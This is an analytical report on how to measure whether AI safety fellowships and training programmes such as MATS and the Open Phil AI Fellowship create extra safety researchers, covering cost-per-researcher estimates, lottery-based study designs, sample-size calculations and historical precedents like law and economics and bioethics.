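Thomas-Walters proposes a study that would need no new survey. Researchers would identify past applicants who scored just above or just below the admission cutoff, then look up whether each was working full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Jobs and publications are largely public. A programme would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use their scores this way, and could add a consent box to future application forms.

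Small differences in score near the cutoff probably don't mean much. The audit cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers, first soon after meeting them and again in retrospect. The average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, so two applicants half a point apart could easily be in the wrong order.

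Individual programmes are too small for a precise result. If 80 percent of admitted applicants and 65 percent of rejected ones ended up in safety, a simple comparison would need about 135 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and a regression discontinuity would need considerably more. According to the audit, cohorts have 60 people at MATS, 30 at the training programme ARENA and 12 to 16 at LASR Labs. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests combining data from several programmes, though this would make it harder to tell which of them worked.

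The scores may also be harder to use than the audit assumes, because MATS has no single score that decides who gets an offer. Researchers could still compare people who narrowly missed a research stream with those who got into it, but they would have to track anyone who entered through another stream or returned in a later round.

One commenter who works with ML4Good objected that the study would examine the wrong people. A programme with 15 participants may exist mainly for the best three, who could achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a comparison of applicants near the cutoff would leave them out. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. Both points are reasonable. The result would help a funder decide whether a programme should admit ten more people, but much less with whether the programme should exist.

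Others suggested admitting some people by lottery. Kidd rejected this for MATS, saying that mentors are volunteers who will work only with the applicants they choose, and that giving them weaker fellows would waste time the field doesn't have. This is a serious objection to a lottery, but it doesn't apply to a study of past applicants, which wouldn't affect future admissions. The larger risk with past data is that a programme could analyse its own records privately and publish only if it liked the results. Researchers could reduce this risk by registering the outcomes and analysis in advance, and having someone judge each person's career without knowing whether they were admitted.

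### From a few months to a PhD

About 28 percent of MATS participants in winter 2023–24 had a PhD or were studying for one. Short programmes have sometimes changed what students did afterwards at university. In the MATS survey, one alumnus had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from the programme into a thesis project. Another said they had interested more people at their university in alignment, and that their supervisor was about to teach a course on safety. A third reported some strain with their supervisor after leaving for a while to work on something unrelated to the PhD. A short programme can also lead a student out of academic research, as with one respondent who planned to pause a PhD for the foreseeable future to join Anthropic.

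These cases suggest that a few months can be enough to change a thesis topic, at least if the student's supervisor allows it. They don't show how often this happens. A funder could find out by comparing the thesis topics of PhD students who attended a programme with those of students who narrowly missed a place.

Although 30 percent of MATS alumni were willing to come unpaid, that figure is a poor guide to how much funding matters for a PhD. Many people could live on savings for ten or twelve weeks, but hardly anyone can for five years, so a PhD stipend may matter more to a student's decision than the MATS stipend did. However, most machine learning PhD students would get a stipend from an assistantship anyway, so a safety fellowship changes the source of their money and perhaps their research topic. A short programme often gives people their first full-time period of safety research.

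MATS alumni most valued having a mentor in safety and a group of people working on similar problems. A PhD fellowship is unlikely to provide either unless the student already has a supervisor in the field. A fellow in a department with no safety researchers might gain less from five years of funding than from one summer with a good mentor. A funder could offer both funding and mentorship, for example by paying for a short programme before the student chooses a supervisor.

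AI Safety Camp's figure of 5 to 10 percent probably overstates the share of people a targeted PhD fellowship would convert to safety research. The camp takes a few weeks of part-time work, so people can join out of curiosity and find that they like the subject. Someone who applies for a fellowship that pays only for safety research has usually already decided to work on it. A long fellowship could have more effect on the quality of their work and whether they stay in the field, but those effects take years to appear and can't be estimated from short programmes' surveys.

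## Whether funding students changes what the field studies

Fellowships may also influence students they don't fund. A safety fellow might join a group that otherwise works on medical imaging, ask labmates to check experiments, present interpretability papers at the weekly meeting, and eventually write one with a classmate. If the classmate then takes up the subject, the fellowship has brought in a researcher whom a survey of its alumni would not count.

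A fellowship can affect students who do not receive it, which economists call a spillover. Spillovers can distort comparisons between fellows and runners-up, who may study in the same department. If a fellow persuades a runner-up to stay in safety, their careers will look alike and the fellowship will seem to have had no effect, even though it influenced both students. To detect this, researchers would have to compare whole departments, such as those where an applicant narrowly won an award and those where one narrowly missed.

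### Classmates, supervisors and future professors

Studies of established scientists suggest that losing a co-author reduces a scientist's output more than losing a department colleague does. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, followed the co-authors of eminent life scientists who died prematurely. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The losses depended more on shared ideas than on working in the same place. Fabian Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) examined German departments after the Nazi government dismissed some of their scientists, and found no evidence that losing excellent colleagues made the remaining scientists less productive. Both studies measured how much scientists published rather than what they chose to study, and a first-year student is probably easier to influence than a professor.

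A supervisor who follows a student into a new topic could have a larger effect, because the supervisor will write grant applications and admit other students. A funded student makes a new topic easier to try, since the student does most of the reading and programming and the supervisor can drop the subject after a paper or two. But the evidence that supervisors follow their students is anecdotal. For example, one professor told Graddy-Reed and colleagues that a student's award had opened a new direction. Myers found that even large grants rarely moved established scientists far, so one student with a stipend may not be enough. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing the papers a supervisor writes without the student before and after the student arrives.

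Supervisors may be more willing to experiment when their own grants are harder to get. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), the National Science Foundation made about 20 percent fewer new grants in fiscal year 2025, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent, although its total funding held steady. The essay also warns that universities may concentrate hiring, facilities and graduate courses in areas where outside money seems available. A department is unlikely to create a professorship because of a few fellowships, but it might if several funders backed the same subject.

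A fellowship's prestige could also spread a topic. Graddy-Reed and colleagues suggest that a competitive award gives students confidence and signals their potential to other researchers. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014), Azoulay, Stuart and Wang found that becoming a Howard Hughes investigator brought a small, short-lived increase in citations to a scientist's existing papers, with a larger effect for people who had been less well known. Students are mostly unknown, so an award may do more for their reputations. But people may admire a fellow without wanting to work on the same problem. An honorable mention from NSF can also help a student's reputation, which makes the effect of winning harder to measure.

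Fellows who become professors can influence a field for decades. Chris Maddison and Zhijing Jin in Toronto, Aditi Raghunathan at Carnegie Mellon and Peter Henderson at Princeton all held one of the two main PhD fellowships in AI safety and now run research groups. But students who win such awards are among the most likely to become professors anyway, and the NSF fellowship had no detectable effect on whether a graduate's first job was on the tenure track. This influence is also slow, since a student who started a PhD in 2018 and became a professor in 2024 would have few doctoral graduates before about 2029.

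### Teaching economics to judges

The best-measured precedent for building a field through training is law and economics in the United States, an approach that analyses legal rules by their costs, benefits and incentives. Conservative foundations and companies paid to spread it from the 1970s. One of the main funders, the John M. Olin Foundation, gave $100,000 in 1974 to a centre run by the legal scholar Henry Manne at the University of Miami, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*. The foundation sponsored fellowships for people with graduate degrees in economics to train in law, and later endowed centres at Harvard, Yale, Chicago and other leading law schools. By the time it closed in 2005, it had spent more than $68 million on the subject.

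Manne's centre also taught economics to sitting federal judges in a two-week course that ran once or twice a year from 1976 to 1998. The organisers paid for a stay at a beachside hotel and let judges bring their families. Almost half of federal judges had attended by the early 1990s, including many appointed by Democrats. Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson lectured, although one regular instructor recalled that the liberal economists mostly got uncontroversial topics.

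*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) measured the course's effect by comparing how each judge's decisions changed after attending with changes among other judges on the same court in the same years. More judges wanted to attend than there were places, and the organisers admitted them in the order they applied, so they could not pick the most sympathetic. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so judges who had attended could not choose cases that suited their new ideas.

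After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, which Ash and colleagues measured by how closely the wording resembled a list of core terms from law and economics. Judges who had attended also ruled against regulatory agencies more often, particularly on labour and the environment, and gave harsher criminal sentences. The sentencing records begin in 1992, so they cover the periods both before and after the course only for judges who attended in its last years. The researchers also can't completely rule out that judges signed up when their views were already shifting, and some of the effect may come from the advanced courses that many took later.

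An earlier working version of the paper also found that judges who had not attended used more economic language in later opinions after sitting with judges who had. The published article's abstract does not mention this result. If it is right, it is unusually good evidence that ideas from a training programme can reach people who never took part, because chance decided which judges sat together.

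The course is more like the gatherings for Open Phil fellows than a PhD stipend. Judges already had secure jobs and did not have to promise anything about their future decisions, so the organisers had to persuade them. The organisers also admitted judges with no special interest in economics, whereas safety programmes look for commitment. A safety funder could copy this by running a short course for machine learning students and admitting them in order of application. This would reach more people who might change their minds, and the order of admission would make the results easier to study. But choosing a new career is a much bigger change than using a new kind of argument in opinions a judge has to write anyway.

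The Olin Foundation's money for students and young academics is harder to assess. It helped pay for one- or two-year posts at law schools for conservatives and moderates who wanted to become professors. Steven Teles, who wrote a 2008 history of the conservative legal movement, thought it too early to tell whether this programme had worked. Law schools had also become more willing to hire conservatives, and Teles found it hard to separate the programme's effect from that change.

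Olin's success did not give it lasting control over the field. In Fortune (2008), the economist Robert Litan said law and economics had become "very niche, highly theoretical, and difficult to understand" and had lost momentum and funding. Academics who join a growing field write for each other and pursue the puzzles they find most interesting, which may not be the ones its funder cared about. Safety research could drift similarly, for instance toward interpretability questions that are interesting but do little to prevent serious harm.

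### Bioethics

Shortly before it started its own fellowship, Open Philanthropy studied how philanthropists had built other fields. Luke Muehlhauser, who did the study, chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk research. The resulting report, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), concludes that the obvious methods, including fellowships, workshops, courses and professorships, "often work".

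Muehlhauser looked most closely at bioethics. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the main authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised questions that the profession mostly neglected. Philosophers and theologians took up these questions, with support from foundations and the federal government. The Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute that opened in 1971. Within three years, the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its early staff wrote some of the most influential documents in the field.

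In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 medical schools that responded required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics. Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and thinks they probably played a major role in this change. He thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without them, though he says this is hard to know.

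Timing seems to have mattered as much as money. When American courts and government commissions needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, trained bioethicists were available and doctors had not claimed authority over the subject. The historian Robert Baker argues that European medical societies kept their authority over ethics, so bioethicists had less influence there, even though the new technologies raised the same questions. If Baker is right, training people worked in America partly because institutions soon wanted their advice. A safety fellowship could similarly matter more if governments later need independent researchers quickly, but a funder can't create that demand by paying stipends.

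The case studies aren't a fair test of how often fellowships build fields, because Muehlhauser picked cases partly for their good histories, and people write fewer histories of fields that never grew. He did include two weak fields, cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology. Early advocates of both sought popular attention and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, and the resulting hostility may have slowed both. Safety funders depend on ordinary machine learning professors to supervise their fellows, so the funders have good reason to avoid a similar quarrel.

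### Other reasons why safety research has grown

Safety research has grown quickly since the PhD fellowships began. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical safety research in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and 500 on policy and other non-technical work, up from 100. These counts are rough and depend on who qualifies as a safety researcher.

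The two main PhD fellowships have named at most 53 fellows between them. Even if all of them had entered the field because of the award, they would make up less than a fifth of the 300 additional technical researchers. Spillovers could raise that share, but too much else changed over the same years to tell from the total whether they did.

AI itself changed the most. Language models gave researchers systems that anyone could question and whose failures were easy to find. A student who would have seen alignment as speculation in 2018 could study it in a working chatbot by 2023. Companies then hired people to make their models safer, so students could expect a well-paid job after graduating. In late 2023, Britain set up a government institute to test advanced models, and other countries followed.

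Research grants also grew much larger than the fellowships. Open Philanthropy's five classes of PhD fellows were expected to cost about $8.7 million in total. In 2025 the funder offered about $40 million in a single call for technical safety research. Some of that money pays for PhD students, whose supervisors may never have met a safety fellow.

Students were moving into AI before these fellowships began. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) sorted the dissertations of 491,896 people who earned American PhDs between 2000 and 2019 into areas that the government considers critical technologies. AI ranked sixth in 2015, but it grew sharply from around 2017 and became the second largest area, after biotechnology. Students who graduated in 2017 had mostly started their PhDs around 2012, six years before Open Philanthropy named its first fellows.

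The number of safety papers can rise just because the field is growing. For example, if AI researchers published 10,000 papers one year and 30,000 a few years later, and 2 percent concerned safety both times, the number of safety papers would triple from 200 to 600 even though researchers were no more interested in safety. The share of papers that concern safety is therefore a better measure than the number, but it would also rise, even without fellowships, if language models made safety more interesting to everyone.

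Funders also respond to students' interest. The Anthropic Fellows Program began when many researchers already wanted to move into safety, and applications to the Cooperative AI Foundation rose in 2026. When interest leads funders to offer fellowships, interest and fellowships will rise together even if the fellowships have no effect.

Comparing departments would help rule out some of these causes, because new models and company jobs affect students everywhere. Researchers could check whether, after a fellow joined a department, students there who never held a fellowship were more likely to take up safety than students in similar departments without a fellow. But more than half of the Open Phil fellows were at Berkeley or Stanford, and few other departments resemble those two. Both are also close to the main AI companies, which recruit their students and employ some of their professors.

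### Whether funders narrow the agenda

If funding students can shift a field, funders gain some power over what it studies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares large technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. Tobacco companies used grants to improve their image and find scientists whose work suited them. At four leading computer science departments, more than half of the professors whose funding the researchers could identify had received money from large technology companies.

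This figure measures how common the funding is, not what it changed. Prominent professors attract money from many sources, and a company may support someone's existing research without asking for anything in return. Myers's finding that funding shifts scientists only to topics close to their current work also makes it unlikely that many professors abandoned a subject to please a sponsor.

A company can influence a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose ten professors study how to make chatbots refuse harmful requests and ten study whether companies should release them at all. If a company funds only the first group, those professors can admit more students, run larger experiments and publish more. A few years later the first subject will dominate, although every professor has followed their own interests. The difference between what funded and unfunded researchers study would be a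 selection effect, so it wouldn't show that funding had steered any individual fellow. But the choice of whom to fund can still change what the field studies, provided the unfunded group can't find equivalent money elsewhere.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made a different criticism in 2024, based on a study of how the AI safety community develops and spreads its ideas through career advice, online forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that moral convictions about humanity's long-term future have become closely tied to claims about what AI will do. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the study when it describes the culture behind much of today's research and policymaking. A summary from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, adds that members of the community now work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations, which ensures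 their continued influence on the debate. Critics worry that this leaves less attention for the harm AI systems already do, such as discrimination.

Fellowships could reinforce such a culture, especially where fellows, mentors and selectors all know one another. Evidence from biology suggests that a close-knit group can discourage newcomers even without meaning to. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) that after an eminent scientist died, people who had never worked with that scientist published more in the scientist's area. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

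One reply is that funding an unusual subject adds variety to machine learning as a whole, even if the people who study it mostly agree with each other. This argument is convincing for theoretical alignment, which few universities would otherwise support. It is less convincing for subjects that companies already fund, where more money may mainly help an established approach.

PhD fellowships are also less likely than short programmes to isolate people. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk may have lost some of academia's strengths by building their own intellectual ecosystem. MATS alumni most often published on a forum where many readers share their concerns. A PhD student has to satisfy a thesis committee and conference reviewers who may think the subject misguided. This can push students toward uncontroversial topics,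 but it forces them to defend assumptions that a sympathetic mentor might not question.

Safety funders also differ in what they want. The Future of Life Institute discourages its fellows from joining Anthropic, while Anthropic runs a fellowship partly to hire people. A student who disagrees with one funder can apply to another, as long as several fellowships are open. PhD students have less choice than they did in 2022 because the Buterin fellowship is paused and the Open Phil fellowship has closed.

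Refusing philanthropic or company money doesn't free students from a funder's priorities either, because governments have priorities of their own.

### Moving fellowships between fields at the National Science Foundation

NSF has recently shown how a government can redirect fellowships. Its graduate programme has long funded promising people across the sciences, and has roughly matched each field's share of awards to its share of applications. NSF had already named AI, quantum information science and computationally intensive research as areas of emphasis for its 2021 awards, and more than 3,000 researchers signed a petition expressing concern, according to Grens in *Scientists Oppose NSF’s New Graduate Fellowship Priority*.

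The emphasis became much stronger in 2025. NSF announced only 1,000 awards in April, instead of the expected 2,300, then added 500 in June. *Selection Bias for Fields of Study in NSF's 2025 GRFP Awards* found that the June awards excluded the life sciences entirely, although they had the most applicants. Applicants had chosen their subjects the previous autumn, so the June decision can't have influenced their proposals, only which ones received money.

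In the call for 2026 applications, NSF said it would fund every eligible field while emphasising areas that matched the administration's priorities. It also excluded second-year graduate students, to reach people at the start of their training. This should give the awards more influence over the choice of supervisor. NSF's *Additional FAQ* gives the number of 2026 awards as 2,500, while Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move* gives 2,599. The table uses 2,599. The 2025 numbers for AI and quantum science were calculated from the growth rates in the Scientific American article.

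| Area | 2025 awards | 2026 awards | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 1,500 | 2,599 | 73% |
| Engineering | 406 (27.1%) | 914 (35.2%) | 125% |
| Biological sciences | 214 (14.3%) | 486 (18.7%) | 127% |
| AI and machine learning | about 88 (5.9%) | 103 (4.0%) | 17% |
| Quantum science | about 38 (2.5%) | 53 (2.0%) | 39% |

AI and quantum science received more awards, but their shares fell because the total grew faster, although the article calls them big winners. Engineering gained the most places. Biology, which received 21 to 27 percent of awards in the decade before 2025, recovered only partly. The categories are imperfect because an engineering student who builds machine learning systems may not be counted under AI.

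Changes like these may not show in a funder's budget, because spending on a subject is a poor guide to how many students the funder supports. NSF committed $387 million to the programme in 2025, up from $228 million in 2024, yet it made 536 fewer awards. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks research funding, found that the agency had begun setting aside the money for all three years of each fellowship at once instead of one year at a time.

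The reallocation changed who received fellowships, but nobody knows yet whether it changed what students study. A biologist who was turned down in 2025 may well have stayed in biology as a research assistant, and an AI student who received a fellowship had already planned to study AI. In normal years, the reallocation would therefore have had little effect on what students study. But with fewer new grants to pay assistants, more of the rejected biologists may have had to change plans.

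Later applicants can respond to the priorities, but it would be unwise to choose a five-year PhD because of priorities that may change before the second year. *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year* (Zhang, 2026) reports that NSF expects to make 1,500 awards in 2027 and has removed STEM education from the eligible fields. Gisèle Muller-Parker, who used to help run the programme, expects the low number of awards to discourage applicants and narrow the range of fields they come from.

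Researchers could use the 2025 decision to measure how much fellowships steer students. Around 2030, they could compare the dissertations of life scientists who would probably have won under the old rules with those of similar applicants who won in earlier years. They would need to account for the cuts to research grants over the same period. The comparison would show how many students stayed in their subject without a fellowship, a figure safety funders lack for their own runners-up.

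## How many extra safety researchers a fellowship might produce

A funder deciding whether to pay for another class of fellows can estimate the cost of each extra safety researcher, meaning someone who would not have done safety research without the fellowship. The estimate depends on the cost of a fellowship, which funders publish, and on additionality, the share of fellows who become extra safety researchers, which nobody has measured.

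### Cost per extra researcher

The first four classes of the Open Phil AI Fellowship had 30 members. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* and its 2019, 2020 and 2021 counterparts put the total expected cost over five years at about $7.06 million, or $235,000 per fellow. Using Open Philanthropy's lower figure of $1 million for the 2021 class, the average would be about $225,000. Both averages leave out the 2022 class because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid half the cost of five of its members. Allowing for that, a fellow in that class cost about $216,000.

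The cost per extra researcher is then

cost per extra researcher = cost per fellow ÷ additionality

| Assumed additionality | Extra researchers among 30 fellows | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | $2.4 million |
| 20% | 6 | $1.2 million |
| 50% | 15 | $470,000 |

It is very unlikely that 50 percent of the fellows became safety researchers because of the fellowship. Only about half of the 30 are known to have done safety research during or after the award, so the fellowship would have to be responsible for all of them, including those who had already mentioned safety in their profiles when they won.

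Eight fellows in these classes took up safety without having mentioned it in their profiles, which gives a rough ceiling on the fellowship's effect. If all eight changed because of the award, and the others would have done the same work anyway, additionality was 27 percent and each extra researcher cost about $880,000. The ceiling could be somewhat higher if the award also kept people in the field, or if the count misses some fellows' safety papers. If additionality was 10 percent, the fellowship accounts for about three of the eight, and the rest changed along with their field or their employer.

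The result is far above the $12,000 to $30,000 that Holton and Yagudin estimated for AI Safety Camp, but the camp doesn't pay for anyone's PhD. A fellow also does research during the award, and some of it is useful to the funder even if the fellow would have done it anyway.

### Earlier starts, better work and places others would have filled

A count of extra researchers leaves out some benefits and drawbacks. To compare them, suppose that additionality is 10 percent and that each of the three extra researchers spends ten years on safety. The programme then adds 30 years of research for $7.06 million. Each row below changes one assumption and converts the resulting total into an equivalent number of researchers who each spend ten years on safety.

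| Change to the basic case | Equivalent extra researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | $2.4 million |
| Nine other fellows start safety research two years earlier | 4.8 | $1.5 million |
| Twelve other fellows produce 20% more for five years | 4.2 | $1.7 million |
| A supervisor uses the freed grant money to bring one more student into safety | 4.0 | $1.8 million |
| One of the three takes a post that an equally good person would have filled | 2.0 | $3.5 million |
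| All three leave the field after five years | 1.5 | $4.7 million |

Earlier starts matter even more to a funder who thinks safety research is urgent. If each year of research is worth 20 percent less than the year before, the first two years make up 40 percent of the value of a ten-year career. Counting the nine earlier starts would then lower the cost to about $1.1 million.

Few of these inputs have good evidence behind them.

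| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per fellow | $235,000 | The funder's estimate, made before it had spent the money |
| Fellows who do safety research | About half | A count of well-known papers and jobs, so probably too low |
| Additionality | 10% | A guess, with a rough ceiling of 27% |
| Time in the field | 10 years | A guess |
| Earlier start | 2 years for nine fellows | A guess |
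| Extra output | 20% for five years | Jacob and Lefgren's estimate for biomedical postdocs, applied to PhD students in another field |
| Effect on other people's places | One person either way | A guess |

Additionality deserves the most attention because its plausible range is so wide. If additionality is 2 percent, each extra researcher costs almost $12 million. Halving the stipend would change this estimate much less than learning whether additionality is 2 or 20 percent.

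### A study that could measure additionality

A funder could replace the guess about additionality with a measurement by doing four things:

1. Keep the ranked list. Before announcing decisions, the funder stores each applicant's scores, proposal and earlier papers. It also registers a public definition of safety research, so that nobody can adjust the definition after seeing the results.
2. Draw lots where possible. The panel funds the outstanding applicants, rejects the weak ones, and lets chance decide among finalists it can't separate.
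3. Follow the runners-up as closely as the winners. Researchers look up everyone's papers, thesis and job on the same dates, some of them well after the award has ended.
4. Code the papers blind. Two readers independently decide whether each paper concerns safety, using a copy without names or acknowledgements, since authors often thank their funder there.

Public records are better than a survey for the third step. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two trials by Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work improving animals' lives. It had 134 applicants for a careers call and 321 for an online course, and accepted about half of each group at random. Six months later it surveyed everyone, but the people it had turned away were less likely to answer, which could have created a difference between the groups even if the advice had no effect.

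The organisation also looked people up on LinkedIn, which avoids this problem. It interpreted the results as tentative evidence that both services worked. A reanalysis by the research group Rethink Priorities found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant.

### How many people the study needs

The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. Let p1 be the share of winners who do safety research, p0 the share of losers, and p the average of the two. The number needed in each group is

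n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0))]² ÷ (p1 − p0)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5 percent significance level. The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent power, its chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a rise from 50 to 70 percent, the top of the fraction is 3.72 and the bottom is 0.04, so the study needs about 93 people in each group.

| Share doing safety research, losers and winners | People needed in each group |
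|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 |
| 50% and 60% | 387 |
| 50% and 62% | 267 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |

The two best-known PhD programmes have named at most 53 fellows between them, so they could not have supplied 93 winners even if they had chosen every fellow by lottery. The Future of Life Institute chose eight PhD fellows in 2022 from almost 100 applications, according to its *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (2022), and would have needed 12 rounds of that size to supply 93 winners.

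A 20-point effect may also be optimistic. Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022), in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, randomly offered high-school students places in science and engineering programmes at an elite technical university. Within six years, 52 percent of the control group had earned a degree in these subjects, compared with 64 percent of students offered a one-week or six-week residential programme. Much of this 12-point rise probably came from students going to better colleges, which a PhD fellowship can't easily reproduce. Detecting a 12-point effect on safety fellows would take about 267 people in each group.

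Researchers need fewer winners if they follow more losers, who receive no stipend. Following three losers for each winner would reduce the number of winners needed from 93 to about 62, with 186 losers. But all 186 would have to be finalists good enough to enter the draw.

A study might also need fewer people if it recorded the share of each person's papers that concern safety, rather than only whether the person does any safety research. This helps very little if most people write either no safety papers or only safety papers. If many write both kinds, the shares might have a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points, and a study with about 48 people in each group could detect a 20-point rise in the average share.

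Adjusting for the share of safety papers among each applicant's earlier work would further reduce the number of people needed. If the shares before and after applying had a correlation of 0.6, about 31 people in each group would be enough. This figure depends on guesses about how much the shares vary between people. Detecting a 10-point rise would take four times as many people. A share based on only two papers is very rough, so the count should probably cover several years.

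### Pooling several funders

Even with these improvements, most funders would need partners. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) works through a hypothetical trial of whether a lottery picks better health research than a panel. Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 90 percent power would take 132 funded projects in each group. A large British funder with four panels would need more than seven years just to make the awards. The paper therefore recommends that funders work together.

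Funders have already pooled data on a much larger scale. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* describes how the institute combined more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders, using a platform that lets funders share records confidentially.

Safety funders could similarly pool their results, but they would need to compare each programme's winners with its own losers before averaging. Otherwise, differences between applicants to FLI and to the Cooperative AI Foundation would look like effects of the awards. The average may also not describe any of the programmes well, since one may accept any topic in AI and another only work on existential risk. If the funders together had 20 winners a year, they would reach 93 in about five years and 387 in about 19.

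### Runners-up who win other fellowships

Some unsuccessful applicants will win another safety fellowship, which shrinks the difference between them and the successful applicants. Suppose that 70 percent of people with a fellowship do safety research and 50 percent of people without one do. If 40 percent of unsuccessful applicants find another fellowship that works equally well, 58 percent of them will do safety research. The difference falls from 20 points to 12, and the study needs about 250 people in each group instead of 93.

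Researchers should not simply exclude these losers, because they are probably among the best and most committed. The 12-point difference is the right estimate of what a funder's own award adds while other fellowships exist. To estimate the effect of having any safety fellowship, researchers can use the draw as an instrumental variable and divide the 12 points by the 60-point difference in the share of people who hold one, which again gives 20 points.

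The study therefore needs a record of everyone's later awards. *Early-career setback and future career impact* did part of this for biomedical scientists by matching applicants' names to National Science Foundation grants. It found no significant difference in these grants between narrow winners and narrow losers over ten years, though it could not rule out money from other sources. Safety funders could track later awards much more easily by checking one another's lists of winners. They could also hold a joint draw, in which each person applies once and chance decides whether any of the funders pays. Fewer losing applicants would then be funded elsewhere, and the number of awards would not fall.

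### Funders that draw lots

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 for up to two years of unusually ambitious health research. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) describe the process in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Three reviewers read each anonymous application and vote on whether the idea is viable and potentially transformative. Applications with at least two yes votes each receive a random number, and the council funds them in ascending order until the money runs out. From 2013 to 2019, 86 of 394 applications reached the draw and 56 won funding.

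*The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) used this lottery as an experiment. It followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years and found that winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers. But the 95 percent interval ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so the grants could have reduced output by a third or raised it by more than a third. A lottery of this size for a safety fellowship would probably give an equally imprecise estimate of how many extra safety researchers the fellowship produced.

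A lottery used only to break ties produces even fewer cases. The Swiss National Science Foundation allows one for fellowships that send new PhDs abroad for up to two years. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (Bieri, Roser and colleagues, 2021) studied a round in which panels put only eight of 134 applications into a draw and funded four of them. At that rate, it would take 24 rounds to produce 93 winners. A safety funder that wanted a useful answer would have to award most of its places by lottery. The British Academy does this for its small research grants, drawing lots among all the applications that pass a quality threshold.

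### Objections to the study

A lottery gives some places to weaker applicants, but the loss should be small if only near-equals enter, since panels are not very good at ranking them. Bieri and colleagues cite earlier studies in which two independent panels judging the same applications agreed on 65 to 83 percent of them. In a trial described in the UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)*, the consistency of reviewers' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine. The unit argues that there is too little evidence to call lotteries a highly effective funding tool. That matters less here, because the purpose of the lottery would be to measure the fellowship's effect, which it could do without improving selection.

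Applicants may also find a lottery unfair. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 63 percent of respondents found one acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25 percent did not. For other grants, 40 percent favoured lotteries and 37 percent opposed them. Only 39 percent of applicants replied, and winners were much more favourable than those the panel had declined. Some respondents suggested funding the outstanding applications first and drawing lots among the rest, as this study would. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* reports that among German applicants to a scheme that holds its lottery before any peer review, 49.6 percent preferred that method and 47.8 percent preferred the usual one.

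Funders can make a lottery easier to accept by explaining it before people apply and telling those who lose that they qualified. The New Zealand council describes these applicants as "Fundable but not funded". This may also mean fewer of them give up on the field.

The cost depends on how much the researchers try to measure. Stafford and colleagues suggest perhaps £1 million for their trial, roughly the price of five Open Phil fellowships. Coding papers is much cheaper. If two readers each spent five minutes per paper on ten papers from each of 186 people, the work would take 310 hours in total. The funder would have paid the stipends anyway, so they add no cost.

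Privacy is harder to protect in small programmes. A reader who knows the field could identify the only unsuccessful applicant from a particular university, and might think less of that person. An outside group could hold the list, replace names with codes before anyone analyses the data, and publish only pooled totals. Applicants should also be able to refuse to take part without harming their chances, though the comparison becomes less reliable if many unsuccessful applicants refuse.

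The most serious difficulty is that results come slowly. Fellows chosen in 2027 might finish their PhDs in 2032, and a count three years later would be made in 2035. A funder who expects the most important decisions about AI to be made before then would learn too late whether the fellowships had worked. The funder could look at earlier signs, such as the student's choice of supervisor after one year and thesis proposal after three, but these don't show who stays in the field.

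Open Philanthropy could get a partial answer within months from records it may still hold. It turned down about 1,100 applications in the first four rounds, and most of those applicants have had time to finish a PhD. Following the 150 highest-ranked runners-up would estimate p0 to within about 8 percentage points, enough to show whether a large share of strong applicants went into safety without the fellowship. But because there are only 30 fellows to compare them with, the study would have 80 percent power only for a difference of at least 28 points, which is about the largest difference the fellows' later work suggests is possible.
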